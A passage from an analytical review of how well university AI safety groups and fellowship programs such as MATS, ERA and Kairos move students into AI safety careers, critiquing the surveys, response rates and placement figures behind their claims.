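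The memos came from a writing fellowship, the group's most demanding program. Twelve people signed up for eight weekly workshops. Five finished, and a sixth planned to complete her memo over the summer. The completion rate was much lower than in the policy courses at Georgia Tech or Harvard, but the fellowship asked busy students to write a think-tank paper in their spare time, while those courses involved reading and discussion. Many fellows missed workshops or came without having done the work. Robins doubts that the program was worth his time or the fellows', and would replace it with a reading group.

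### Groups that name employers or publish no outcomes

The first part of Stanford AI Alignment's mission is to accelerate students into "highly-impactful careers in AI safety". The group does not appear to have published how many students it has helped into such careers. *The Tree of Life* (2022) contains only the founder's plans for the 2022–23 school year, including outreach and career support.

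The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (2023) brought together 38 participants and 12 researchers in spring 2023 for a research program that grew into SPAR. No career counts seem to exist for those participants, or for members of the groups at Wisconsin and Oxford. A follow-up of the 38 would be useful, though not all of them were Berkeley students. Oxford's group, OAISI, became independent only in summer 2024, so many of its first undergraduates may still be studying.

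Cambridge's group, CAISH, mentions alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in an advertisement for its *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* course, but gives no numbers. The course is open to professionals as well as students, so some of these alumni could have been well into their careers when they joined. MIT AI Alignment also lists employers without numbers, and says that some alumni work in policy, government and other non-technical roles.

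*News*, a log kept by Columbia's group, CAIAC, lists the group's talks, trips, courses and socials in detail from February 2025 to February 2026. In November 2025, four speakers told students about doing research at places such as MATS, but the log doesn't include a count of members who went on to do the same.

In a comment on Yixiong and Parv's post, a University of Chicago organizer estimated that giving very junior students their first research experience could make them candidates for jobs at safety organizations about a year sooner. The organizer still expected the whole process to take three years or more.

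This literature rarely covers groups outside North America and Britain. One exception is a comment on *AI Safety University Organizing* by a co-founder of the then-new group at the University of Buenos Aires. Most participants there did the reading, but almost nobody did the exercises. One regular was a physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in her research, so a group's intake may include people who don't need a new career.

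*AI Safety University Organizing* compiles retrospectives from seven student groups. There were about 70 groups by then, and 11 were asked for about two pages each. The guidelines suggested covering the group's theory of how it does good, its structure, advertising, activities, funding and relations with other clubs, but not what members had gone on to do. Any group could have added this, but organizers writing for other organizers tend to write about what the reader can copy, such as where to advertise, whether to print the readings and how much food to buy.

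### Why organizers are so easy to find

Nearly all the people whose careers can be checked are organizers. Parv Mahajan, the Georgia Tech organizer now at METR, co-wrote the 2026 retrospective of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, so its account of his career is partly his own. He became an organizer within about a week of a dinner with Yixiong.

William Anderson describes himself on his website as a MATS fellow who works on the security of systems made up of several AI agents. UW-Madison's *Anderson, William* confirms that he is a former director of the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative. Nikola Jurković, a former deputy director of the Harvard group, interned at METR in summer 2024. CAIAC listed him as working there when its members heard him speak in August 2025.

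Sam Marks is the clearest example at a frontier lab. He organized the joint Harvard and MIT intro fellowship in 2022 and is an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, according to both AISST and Columbia's log. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University in between, so he is only loosely an example of a student who went from a campus group to Anthropic.

The best policy example is Ben Edelman, a member who is not known to have been an organizer. He finished a computer science PhD at Harvard in 2024. According to AISST's review from that year, he was about to start at the US AI Safety Institute through TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technical people in policy roles. Because he had not yet started, this is weaker evidence than a job he already held.

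A participant who attended eight dinners leaves little trace, whereas organizers write the retrospectives and appear on the group's website.

They were also unusual before they joined or founded their groups. Before founding the George Washington group, Robins had taken an AI governance course and spent a summer running public workshops on AI safety. The British Columbia founders had attended a workshop in another country. One committee member listed in OAISI's *Current members* had learned about AI safety through the effective altruism community at a previous university, so the Oxford group was not their introduction to the subject.

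Organizers also get things from a group that participants don't. Robins spent about 15 hours a week on his, more than on any of his classes. In return he got a mentor from a Washington think tank, with calls every other week, and a four-day retreat in the Bay Area with organizers from across the country. Lucy, the British Columbia co-founder, spent her second semester on the Pivotal Fellowship in London while the rest of the team ran the programs. She and Josh found that leading a group made professionals more willing to talk to them, and they describe organizing as their way into the field. A student group may well do more for the dozen people who run it than for the 50 who take its courses, in which case the organizers' careers are a poor guide to the participants'.

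Even among organizers, those who found a job in the field are more likely to be recorded. When Robins wrote his account in 2026, he was still looking for a role in AI safety or policy and had "nothing locked down yet". Stanford EA's alumni page mentions someone who set up AI safety programs at MIT and Harvard and now works on strengthening democracy at Civitech. The page is unfinished, with several entries that still read "Alumni Name", so his job there needs checking. There must be others like him, but clubs have little reason to write about them.

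### The figures side by side

In the table below, "named" means a group mentions at least one person, program or employer of that kind without giving a total. A blank cell means the group's accounts described above give no figure. The totals and ranges for Georgia Tech's courses and the number of Harvard authors come from adding up the groups' own details.

| Group | Period | Possible denominators | Total in safety roles | Training programs | Safety research | Frontier labs | Policy and government | How the group knows |
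|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 2024–25 | about 50 participants | about 7 | named | | | | organizers' knowledge |
| Georgia Tech | 2024–25 | 96–128 course places | | | | | | |
| Georgia Tech | 2025–26 | about 169 accepted; 50–100 active members | over 15, including training programs | named | named | named | named | |
| Harvard and MIT | autumn 2022 | about 130 enrolled; about 60 still attending | | | | | | |
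| Harvard | summer 2024 | 16 named authors | | | named | named | named | review of members' publications |
| George Washington | spring 2026 | about 50 attendees; about 12 active members | | | | | 3, in any technology policy or think-tank role | exit survey |
| MIT | alumni to 2026 | | | | named | named | named | |
| Cambridge | undated | | | | | named | named | |
| Oxford | undated | | | named | | | | organizers' biographies |
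| Berkeley | spring 2023 | 38 research participants | | | | | | |
| Columbia | 2025–26 | | | | | | | |
| Stanford | | | | | | | | |
| Wisconsin | | | | | | | | |
| Chicago | | | | | | | | |

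## Surveys of career plans and of what brought people into the field

Participants can take years to find jobs in the field, so some organizers instead ask them about their career plans near the start of a course and again at the end. The main funder has asked people who already work on AI risk, or seem likely to, what brought them into the field. Both kinds of survey tend to miss people who lose interest.

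### Plans at the start and end of one course

The British Columbia founders surveyed participants in their intro fellowship in autumn 2024, after the first session and again after the seventh and last. Participants anonymously rated their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

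The first three rows of the table come from *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. The other two can be calculated from them if "strongly disagree" counts as 1 and "strongly agree" as 5.

| | Session 1 | Session 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 22 | 16 |
| Mean | 3.41 | 3.69 |
| Median | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Sum of all answers (calculated) | 75 | 59 |
| People who answered 4 or 5 (calculated) | 11 | 8 |

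The mean rose by 0.28 points, equivalent to four or five of the 16 later respondents each moving one step up the scale. The median stayed at 3.5, so exactly half of the respondents agreed with the sentence each time.

Dropout alone could have produced the whole rise, without the course changing anyone's mind. Suppose the 16 people who answered at the end were all among the first 22 and gave the same answer both times. The six who left would then account for the 16-point drop in the total score, so their answers would have averaged about 2.7, slightly below neutral.

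Given the medians, this explanation is possible but a little strained. The number of people who agreed fell from 11 to 8, so if it were right, three of the six leavers must have agreed. At least two of the other three must have strongly disagreed to bring the average down to 2.7. It is more likely that some unenthusiastic people left and a few others changed their minds, and some people may have answered only the second time. The course had 32 places, so about ten participants hadn't answered in session 1.

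The 0.28-point difference could also be due to chance. The founders don't report how widely the answers varied, but a standard deviation of one point would be ordinary for a scale like this. With that much variation, separate groups of 22 and 16 students drawn from the same population would differ by at least 0.28 points about 40 percent of the time. The survey also can't rule out a real rise of half a point. Josh, the founder who analyzed it, concluded that a big effect was unlikely, but he also had the impression from leading discussions that people weren't changing their plans. The survey results alone support a weaker conclusion, that the effect could have been anywhere from zero to moderate.

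If each participant had written the same made-up code word on both of their forms, the founders could have used the 38 forms to compare each person's two answers without knowing whose they were. Asking before the first two-hour session, instead of after it, would have kept any effect of that session out of the starting figure. Josh forgot to run the survey in the second term, so there are no results from a second course to compare.

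### Why the plans changed so little

Half of the respondents already said in week one that they intended to work on catastrophic AI risk. A course can't do much to persuade them to do so, though it may help them in other ways. Gabriel Wu, the former Harvard director now at OpenAI, told Asya Bergal that members of the Harvard group made sure he applied for things, which made him much more likely to attend a research bootcamp. A question about intentions would not measure that kind of help, because his intention need not have changed.

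Josh gives the shortage of jobs as one reason why half didn't agree, and he also blames it for the group's placement record. Someone who is convinced by the arguments but doubts she could get a job may truthfully answer that she doesn't intend to pursue one. If that was common in Vancouver, a more persuasive course wouldn't have helped, but contacts and research experience might have.

His other explanations are that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments about AI risk, and that few people ever take an idea seriously enough to rearrange their lives around it. He had started the group believing that AI had at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade, and was confused that participants didn't react as he had. A survey in week seven would miss a change that takes a year, and nobody seems to have surveyed the same participants again.

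The group's advertising may also have lowered the scores. The founders had defined AI safety broadly, to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes, and most of the people who joined cared mainly about those problems. The survey statement covered only global catastrophic risks. A participant who decided during the course to work on algorithmic bias would have had to disagree with it, even though the group had changed her plans.

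Members at USC had doubts like those at British Columbia. A student who helped start the USC group wrote, in a comment on the 2022 update by Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, that "a good chunk" of its members still didn't accept that advanced AI threatens human survival this century. The group had used both conceptual readings and programming exercises, and members seemed to prefer the exercises. So students may enjoy a course and keep attending without accepting the premise that makes a career in AI safety seem urgent.

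### What students said after retreats

The Harvard and MIT organizers were much more encouraged by their two retreats in autumn 2022, which they considered unusually impactful even compared with other retreats. According to their update, "multiple participants" at each retreat indicated that they were significantly more likely to pursue careers in alignment research or related fields such as policy. Many also wanted to stay involved with the groups, and some went on to help organize them.

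The organizers didn't say how many participants "multiple" meant. The 85 attendees can't serve as a denominator, because they included research mentors and guests who already worked in the field. The students were also a favorable sample, since many were among the most engaged people in the intro fellowship. "Significantly more likely" could describe someone whose chance rose from 10 percent to 30 percent, or someone who was already nearly certain.

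The timing also matters because the organizers wrote their update as the term was ending, when the retreats were recent and nobody had had much time to act on a new plan. People who have just spent a weekend with new friends and researchers they admire will probably feel more committed than they will during exams in May.

At least one retreat seems to have led to a job. Adam Kaufman, the Harvard student who went to work at Redwood Research, met its head, Buck Shlegeris, at a retreat run by the Harvard and MIT groups. He told Bergal that he probably wouldn't have his present job if he hadn't talked to Shlegeris there. He could have gained this access to an employer even if the retreat hadn't changed his plans. Bergal's team wants to fund more retreats that connect promising students with professionals, so it would be useful to contact the 2022 attendees and count how many are now in the field.

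### How often intentions turn into behavior

Even if a course or retreat changes what people intend to do, many won't follow through. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared what the two groups did. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, a medium-to-large change, and changed behavior by 0.36 standard deviations, a little over half as much.

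None of this research was about careers in AI safety, and a career is harder to change than most of the things psychologists study. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less influence where people had less control over the behavior. A student can decide by herself to exercise more, but to work at Redwood she has to get through an application process, probably several. A group that raised its participants' intentions should therefore expect a smaller rise in the number who get jobs.

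British Columbia's optional mid-term project was a small example of the gap between intentions and actions, since some participants expressed interest but none did any work on it. Organizers could learn more by asking about actions as well as intentions, such as whether a participant has applied to a program, contacted a researcher or finished a piece of work since the course began. These actions are still far from a career, but they take more effort than agreeing with a survey statement.

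### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

The second type of survey starts with people who have already made progress toward working in the field. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a detailed one between September and November 2020. It surveyed people who did, or were interested in doing, "longtermist" work, meaning work aimed at improving the long-run future. This included work on AI risk, work to prevent catastrophic pandemics, and efforts to recruit more people to such causes.

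Staff and advisers invited 242 people to take the survey, choosing those whose careers they thought had especially high expected value. They offered each person $200 to complete a form that took perhaps three hours. About 90 percent (217 people) responded, so non-response can't have distorted the results much. The selection is a bigger concern, because the funder was surveying people it already thought highly of, and it knew many of them through the same networks it was trying to evaluate.

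In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) reports that 155 respondents, or 71 percent, had had some contact with a local group. They mentioned 66 groups, almost all of them effective altruism groups at universities or in cities. Only a few concentrated on a single topic such as AI safety, so the results are mainly evidence about effective altruism groups rather than AI safety groups.

Open Philanthropy converted the answers into points to compare influences. An influence earned 1 point if a respondent said it had slightly helped them have a positive impact, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot. It lost 1, 3 or 10 points if it had hindered them to the same degree. University groups received 64 percent of the points that went to groups. Their share rose to 76 percent when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents whose careers it considered more valuable.

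These percentages are shares of the credit that went to groups, not of all the credit. Respondents rated 34 influences, including organizations, books and blogs. Groups and online forums together received 10 to 20 percent of the total, according to Rose, so university groups received at most about 15 percent.

That share was divided very unevenly among the groups. Those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 44 percent of all the groups' points, or 53 percent when the points were weighted. Some groups were much older than others and had had more time to influence people.

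Rose also notes that a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some of them said organizing was an important part of how the group helped them. The survey is therefore skewed toward organizers, as are the groups' own records.

The ranking of groups also depended heavily on how Open Philanthropy asked. It first asked respondents to name, without a list, the four factors in their lives that had most increased their expected impact. In these answers, effective altruism groups ranked first or joint first among 34 influences. When respondents worked from a list that Open Philanthropy provided, the groups ranked fourth or seventh, depending on the measure.

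Open Philanthropy's rank moved even further in the opposite direction. It came first or second when it was listed as an option, and thirteenth or fifteenth when respondents had to name influences themselves. Respondents may have been polite, since the survey wasn't anonymous, or seeing the funder's name may have reminded them of a grant. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth later chose an influence from the list over one they had earlier named as a top factor. People don't seem to have a stable ranking of what shaped their careers, so small differences between influences in surveys like this probably mean very little.

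### The 2023 survey and its 25 percent

A similar survey by Open Philanthropy in 2023 produced the figure that supporters of student groups are most likely to quote. Of the 329 respondents, 82 (25 percent) named a university group among the four most important influences on their careers, more than named any other influence. 80,000 Hours came second with 20 percent, and the main effective altruism conferences third with 12 percent.

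Respondents named these influences without seeing a list, which makes the result more convincing than if they had picked from one. But Bergal warns that the sample may not be representative. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that recruit and train people for the field, which may know many former group members. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have led them to think of projects the funder supported. Bergal doesn't give a response rate.

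The 25 percent figure covers both AI safety groups and effective altruism groups, and the effective altruism groups probably account for much of it. Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than directly. She published nine career stories alongside the survey. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving got involved through effective altruism groups at Cambridge, Queensland and Oxford respectively. Kaufman, Wu and Max Nadeau credit the AI safety community at Harvard, and none of the nine credits an AI safety group at any other university.

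In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a much larger survey of people in the effective altruism movement, a similar share of respondents (25.6 percent) said that effective altruism groups were among the largest influences on their ability to do good. This does not confirm the 2023 result, because respondents chose from a set of options, the groups included ones outside universities, and many people in the movement work on global poverty or animal welfare, or have ordinary jobs and donate.

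The 2023 figure is also dated, because it mostly reflects influences from 2020 to 2022, when there were few AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy estimated from the 2020 survey that people often took two to four years between first hearing about effective altruism and being noticed by its advisers. At that pace, the 130 or so students who enrolled in the Harvard and MIT course in autumn 2022 would have started to be noticed between 2024 and 2026. Bergal says that many people now do useful work within a year of getting involved, so a new survey might find a larger role for AI safety groups. But students can now learn about AI risk from the news, so they may have less need to hear about it from a club.

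No one appears to have surveyed a broad sample of AI safety workers on this question in 2025 or 2026 and separated the two kinds of group. Bergal was still using the 2023 numbers in 2026, which suggests her team had nothing newer to publish.

Later accounts simplify the result. Bergal says that 60 percent of respondents named at least one program or organization that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours cites the survey as evidence that fieldbuilding works and describes the respondents as several hundred people "in the field", but some were promising people early in their careers who had not necessarily started work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours also has some interest in the result, because it was one of the influences that respondents named most often.

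### Why these surveys can't give a success rate

The 2023 survey began with people who worked in AI safety, or were close to it, and counted how many had been in a student group. Its one-in-four figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a student who joins a group will enter the field. To estimate that chance, researchers would have to begin with everyone who joined a group and count how many went on to work in AI safety.

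Suppose two groups have each produced five AI safety researchers, and all ten name their group in a survey of people in the field. One group taught 50 students and the other taught 500, so the first sent 10 percent of its students into the field and the second sent 1 percent. The two groups would still look equally successful in the survey, because the students who became teachers, bankers or ordinary software engineers would not have been invited to take it.

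Rose acknowledges that the 2020 results are "primarily data about success stories". They contain very little about people who started toward this work and then turned away, or who might have started in different circumstances. The people who answered any one group's questions are also probably a small fraction of those who took part in it.

The surveys are strong evidence that student groups sometimes influence careers. In them, 82 people independently named a university group as one of the four main influences on their careers, and some of them are probably right, even if others would have found the field anyway. A funder deciding whether groups can work at all has reason to take this seriously. But the surveys don't report how much teaching it took to produce those 82 answers, which a funder would need to know to decide how many groups to pay for.

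These surveys are even weaker evidence about harm. A student who found her campus group cultish or badly run, and avoided the subject afterwards, would not be among the respondents. 80,000 Hours thinks that people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes them curious, but it concedes that people who don't get involved are hard to survey. Student groups are better placed than funders to survey them, because they have the email addresses of everyone who applied to the intro fellowship, including those who dropped out early.

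## Following participants through training programs into jobs

People who don't answer surveys often have a job title online. In 2026 Kairos searched the records of its past participants for people now in the field and counted around 80 in full-time safety or policy roles. This seems to be the closest published figure to a count across student groups. Kairos called the exercise a "shallow retrospective" and gave the figure while announcing $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years.

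### How Kairos arrived at 80

Kairos used an AI agent to research the people in all its historical program data and find those with full-time AI safety jobs. Staff then checked each person the agent had found to confirm the job and decide whether the employer was committed enough to AI safety or policy to count.

In the last step, staff checked only the people the agent had found. This removes mistakes, such as a stranger with the same name as a participant, but it can't restore anyone the agent missed. Kairos calls its figure of 80 conservative, and the method suggests that it is probably a minimum for the number of its participants who hold such jobs.

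Kairos doesn't say how many people were in the records, so the rate can only be roughly guessed from its growth figures. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, to well over 500 places in the latest round, so it must have started at around 100. If four rounds came before this one and grew at a steady pace, they had about 800 participants in total. Pathfinder, which grew from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, might add 200. On those assumptions, about 8 percent of past participants now hold a job that meets Kairos's standard. The real figure could easily be 5 or 12 percent, because the number of rounds is a guess, some people took part twice, and Kairos also runs the Global Challenges Project, a workshop series that existed before Kairos took it over in 2026. Many participants would also still have been at university.

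The 80 people who found jobs could be split between Pathfinder and SPAR in very different ways. If 60 were Pathfinder organizers, about 30 percent of organizers found jobs, compared with 2 or 3 percent of SPAR participants. If only 20 were organizers, the rates were 10 percent and 7 or 8 percent. The first split would be a strong reason to study more closely what organizing does for people, while the second would suggest that the two programs have fairly similar results.

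Neither split would give the rate for ordinary group members. Pathfinder supports the students who run groups, so someone who took an intro fellowship at a Pathfinder-funded club and now works at Redwood Research is missing from Kairos's records unless she also helped run a group, did SPAR or joined another Kairos program. SPAR admits working professionals who may never have joined a campus group. The 80 therefore include some people with no connection to student groups and omit some group members who went on to work in AI safety.

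Kairos doesn't name the employers either, so readers who disagree with its standard can't apply their own. Someone who thinks jobs at frontier labs do harm would want to subtract them. Others might want to know how many of the 80 work for organizations that recruit and train people, including Kairos, which grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time it made the announcement.

### From one to three years down to five to nine months

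When Kairos began in 2024, it worried that students would not be useful in time if very powerful AI arrived soon, so it considered a major change of direction. It has since shortened its estimate of how long students take to have an impact. This has made it "significantly more eager" to support people early in their careers, and is one reason it is putting more money and staff into university groups.

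Time to impact needs a clearer definition because the number has such large consequences. Kairos doesn't say what counts as having an impact or when it starts measuring. Suppose a student spends a year in a campus group, then joins SPAR and gets a job five months later. Her time to impact could be five months, counted from when she joined SPAR, or seventeen, counted from when she joined the group.

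The estimate also covers only the people Kairos considers most promising. Kairos says it has seen a large number of them "converting unusually fast", which sounds more like an impression from several sources than a calculation from dates. If staff judged some people promising partly because they moved quickly, that selection would make the group look fast.

Rapid growth can produce the same illusion. Imagine a program that takes in 100, 200, 300 and 400 people in four successive half-years. In each intake, 2 percent of people find jobs after 6 months, and another 2 percent after each of 12, 18 and 24 months, so the people who find jobs take 15 months on average. But six months after the last intake starts, 40 people will have found jobs, in an average of only 10.5 months, because the largest intakes are also the newest and only their fastest people have had time to find jobs. Kairos's programs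 have grown at least this quickly.

Kairos may still be right about the direction, and the estimate of less than a year, given under Bergal's post, suggests the same direction.

### People who do one program after another

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* starts with people who have already got into a selective program. He chose nine programs that he thinks could lead directly to a job. They range from research programs such as MATS, ERA and the fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) to Talos and Tarbell, which focus more on placing people with employers.

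Clay most likely collected his data in the summer of 2025, since he built the dataset during a summer project and his post was online by February 2026. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 programs by Thomas-Walters, dates the post to January 2024, but that can't be right. MATS had taken only about 220 people by then, and Clay found 218 MATS profiles while estimating that he had located between a third and a half of all alumni.

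Of Clay's 647 people, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 people must have done both. The table gives the five largest programs.

| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
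| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

One in five ERA fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with one in fourteen MATS fellows. This surprised Clay, who considers ERA about as prestigious and competitive as most of the other fellowships. When a student group reports that a member got into ERA, that may therefore be an earlier career step than getting into MATS.

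The overlap is probably larger than 21.5 percent, since LinkedIn profiles often omit junior programs such as SPAR. Clay still found 13 direct moves between SPAR and MATS and 13 between GovAI and ERA, the most for any pair.

Clay thought repeat fellowships didn't seem "enormously efficient". One commenter disagreed and compared them to an undergraduate's internships at several companies. Another wondered how many people come back mainly for the money and would be better served by a grant. Repeat fellowships also affect the outcome figures, because someone on a second or third fellowship can count as "working in AI safety" without ever having had a lasting job.

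Clay's rough estimate that 80 percent of alumni still work in AI safety has a related problem. His dataset includes people who were still in a fellowship when he looked them up, and he may have counted them even though they had not yet had a chance to leave the field.

### MATS alumni in 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 responses, which it reports as 46 percent of alumni, so there were about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied, 49 percent said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they aren't aligned), and another 29 percent said they were doing alignment research independently. Supporters of training programs often cite the combined figure of 78 percent, or 56 people.

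Of the 46 percent of alumni who replied, 78 percent worked on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the 54 percent who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them did.

| | In alignment work | Out of about 157 alumni |
|---|---|---|
| No non-respondent works on alignment | 56 | 36% |
| Half of the non-respondents do | about 98 | about 63% |
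| Every non-respondent does | about 141 | 90% |

Both extremes are very unlikely. People who have left the field are less likely to reply, so the share was probably below 78 percent, but we can't tell from the survey how far below.

The same calculation gives an even wider range for Clay's estimate. If he found half of all alumni and 80 percent of those were in the field, the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. If he found a third, it could be from 27 to 93 percent. MATS's similar figure of 78 percent only weakly confirms his estimate, since MATS alumni make up a third of his data and both methods tend to miss people who quit.

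The 78 percent also includes people in very different situations. One respondent was a first-year graduate student at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS. Another was about to pause a PhD and join Anthropic. Independent researchers often depend on short grants, and one alum called the work "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had applied for safety positions for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and was starting to doubt that they would make much difference.

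Fewer people had found new jobs than the 78 percent suggests. About 39 respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent had accepted an offer. That is at most 25 people, or about a third of all respondents. Some others will already have had a job or found one without formal interviews.

One person in the published statistics (1.4 percent) was working on AI capabilities. MATS had first reported 7 percent, then found that two of the five people it had counted had not finished the program within the period covered. Two of the remaining three had replied too late for the main analysis. Including them would raise the figure to 3 out of 74, or 4 percent, but MATS considers that misleading because the main analysis also excluded other late replies.

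In the survey, alumni reported what kind of work they did, not what kind of employer they had. When a reader asked how many had gone to AI companies, MATS replied that people on the companies' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category and that some had also chosen capabilities. MATS was looking up each person's employer separately and planned to publish the results.

### What newer figures add

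MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, but its published breakdown of employers is too confusing to use. It lists 17 of the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort at an AI safety organization and all 18 at a frontier lab. Across all cohorts, the totals are 95 percent at safety organizations and 81 percent at frontier labs. Most respondents would need two employers for both figures to be right, so the figures must measure something other than where people work now. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organizations, from 50 to over 80 percent. In 2026, a commenter from MATS wrote under the Thomas-Walters audit that an updated impact analysis was under way.

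In an overview of the same work, MATS (2026) warns that the survey skews toward engaged and successful alumni, and recommends using it only as an upper bound. All ten respondents from the fifth program and its extension had published something since MATS, but only a third of respondents from the newest cohort had. This difference mostly reflects how long ago each cohort finished.

MATS also followed up with fellows from its spring 2024 extension. About five months afterwards, it found that 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, 22 percent were doing some safety-related work, and the remaining 17 percent were doing neither. A third were independent researchers. These fellows had been selected for MATS and then for its extension, so even a student who gets into MATS may still have to search for a job in AI safety afterwards.

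Other programs publish higher rates with less detail. Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs, a research program, claims in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos gives 70 percent in an appeal for donations, and its count of 58 out of 83 is specific enough to check. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, says that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but doesn't define an impactful role. Only two of the 17 programs in the audit publish a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and several give different placement figures in different places.

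ERA has the best recent list of policy destinations, which names 27 alumni and their employers. Four are at the British or American government's AI institute, and ten are at policy research organizations such as RAND and GovAI. None is at a frontier lab. ERA has supported over 200 fellows and chose these 27 because they work on risks from frontier AI, so the list is weak evidence of how the rest have done. It is also slightly out of date, since it still places Claire, the alumna now at Microsoft, at GovAI.

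One of the 27, Catherine Brewer, had been involved in Oxford's effective altruism group. Someone could look into the others' time at university to find out how many had belonged to a student group before ERA.

### How many entrants come from student groups

None of MATS, SPAR, ERA or the Horizon Fellowship appears to publish how many of its participants came from a student group. Clay's figures don't include this number either. He found that only 12.4 percent of people had done another fellowship first, and suggests that the programs mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of fellowships, but many of those newcomers could have belonged to a student group.

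In the winter of 2023–24, 48 percent of the 63 people at MATS were studying for a bachelor's degree, a master's or a PhD. These roughly 30 students could have come straight from a student group, though there is no sign that most did. Some of the other 33 may have belonged to one before they graduated. MATS also looks for people much later in their careers, and *How to get into MATS* mentions senior policymakers alongside undergraduates.

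MATS asks applicants about earlier involvement in AI safety, including courses and research programs. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking* reports that the summer 2026 form swapped the follow-up questions for these two categories, so answers about specific programs are unreliable unless the applicant ticked both. Even without this error, MATS would have had to decide whether an eight-week campus reading group counted as a "structured course".

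The number of kinds of involvement that applicants listed barely predicted whether a mentor would rank them. Given one applicant whom a mentor had ranked and one whom no mentor had, the number would identify the ranked applicant about 52 or 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. MATS suspects that the count treats one substantial program the same as three superficial ones. So listing an intro fellowship on a CV may not help much by itself, though what a student learned there might.

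### Why the rates can't be multiplied

Nobody has published the share of student group participants who go through a training program into an AI safety job, and combining two other figures may not give a reliable estimate. For example, a group might know that 10 of its 200 past participants got into MATS, and read that 78 percent of MATS alumni work on alignment. It might then multiply 5 percent by 78 percent and conclude that MATS has brought about 4 percent of its participants, or eight people, into the field.

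The calculation works only if the group's ten people do as well as other MATS fellows. In the invented figures below, 20 of every 100 fellows come from student groups, and 78 of the 100 end up in alignment work whether or not the fellows from student groups do as well as the rest.

| | From student groups (20) | Everyone else (80) | All fellows (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group members do worse | 10 (50%) | 68 (85%) | 78 (78%) |
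| Group members do better | 18 (90%) | 60 (75%) | 78 (78%) |

The group should expect five of its ten MATS fellows to be in the field in the first case and nine in the second. The 78 percent would also be possible if no fellows from student groups were in the field, because all 78 successes could be among the 80 other fellows.

Participants from student groups could plausibly be either less or more likely than other participants to move into jobs after the program. Undergraduates often have to go back and finish their degrees, while a fellow with a PhD can take a job the following month. In the 2024 survey, 60 percent of respondents had a master's or a doctorate. But a student who has organized a group for two years may be more committed to the field than an engineer trying it out for a summer. A breakdown of outcomes by education and earlier involvement would help settle this, and MATS would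 be well placed to produce one.

A student group that wants to predict how many of its members will be admitted to a program has the same difficulty. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers to 2,203 applicants, a rate of 5.7 percent, according to its *10.0 process & design questions*. At that rate, 20 applicants would receive about one offer, but MATS found large differences between applicants. It scored them on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched its own reference ranking, then divided them into five bands by score. Mentors ranked 15.1 percent of the top band and 3.8 percent of the bottom one. Members of an AI safety club have probably discussed those risks at length and may score well, but they may also have less research experience than the average applicant.

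Past job rates are also a poor guide for new entrants. The 78 percent figure is for people who joined between 2021 and 2023, when the program was much smaller and easier to enter. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Today's fellows may be stronger on average, but they also face more competition for jobs. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research programs in 2026.

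Multiplication can also count one person more than once. At Clay's rate of 80 percent for each program, a group would count one student who did ERA and then MATS as 1.6 people in the field. It would miss anyone who went straight from the club into a job or took another route, such as TechCongress.

A group with ten MATS alumni doesn't need MATS's average at all. An organizer can look up ten people in an afternoon.

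## Why a job does not show that the group caused it

An organizer can look up where ten MATS alumni work, but to learn what her group contributed, she would also need to know where they would have worked without it. She can't find that on LinkedIn. Most groups and programs either don't address the question or ask their own alumni.

### Entering the field, entering sooner and doing better work

Suppose that without the campus group, the MIT student who joins Redwood Research in 2029 would have become a database engineer and never thought about AI risk again. In that case, the group added a whole career to the field.

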